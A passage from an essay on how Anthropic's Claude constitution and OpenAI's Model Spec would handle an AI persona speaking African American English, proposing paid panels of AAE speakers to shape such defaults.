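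Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, relies even more on general principles. It lets companies that build on Claude give it another name and personality, but Claude must not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. Liv's profile said it was an AI, so that rule would not have ruled it out. The constitution lists fairness among the values Claude should weigh but has no specific rule about dialect. The model would therefore have to judge whether a character like Liv demeaned anyone, and its judgment would be biased if it associated AAE with rudeness and ignorance.

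OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the company wants AI that "more people can access, understand, and help shape". Under OpenAI's chain of command, an AAE speaker can shape the model's behaviour as a user, or as a developer if she builds a product, but neither role gives her a say when somebody else asks the model for her dialect. The company could give AAE speakers that say by paying a panel of them to write the examples and review the output before a launch. The panel members would disagree, as the people in the survey did, but the company would at least know what they disagreed about before it chose a default.
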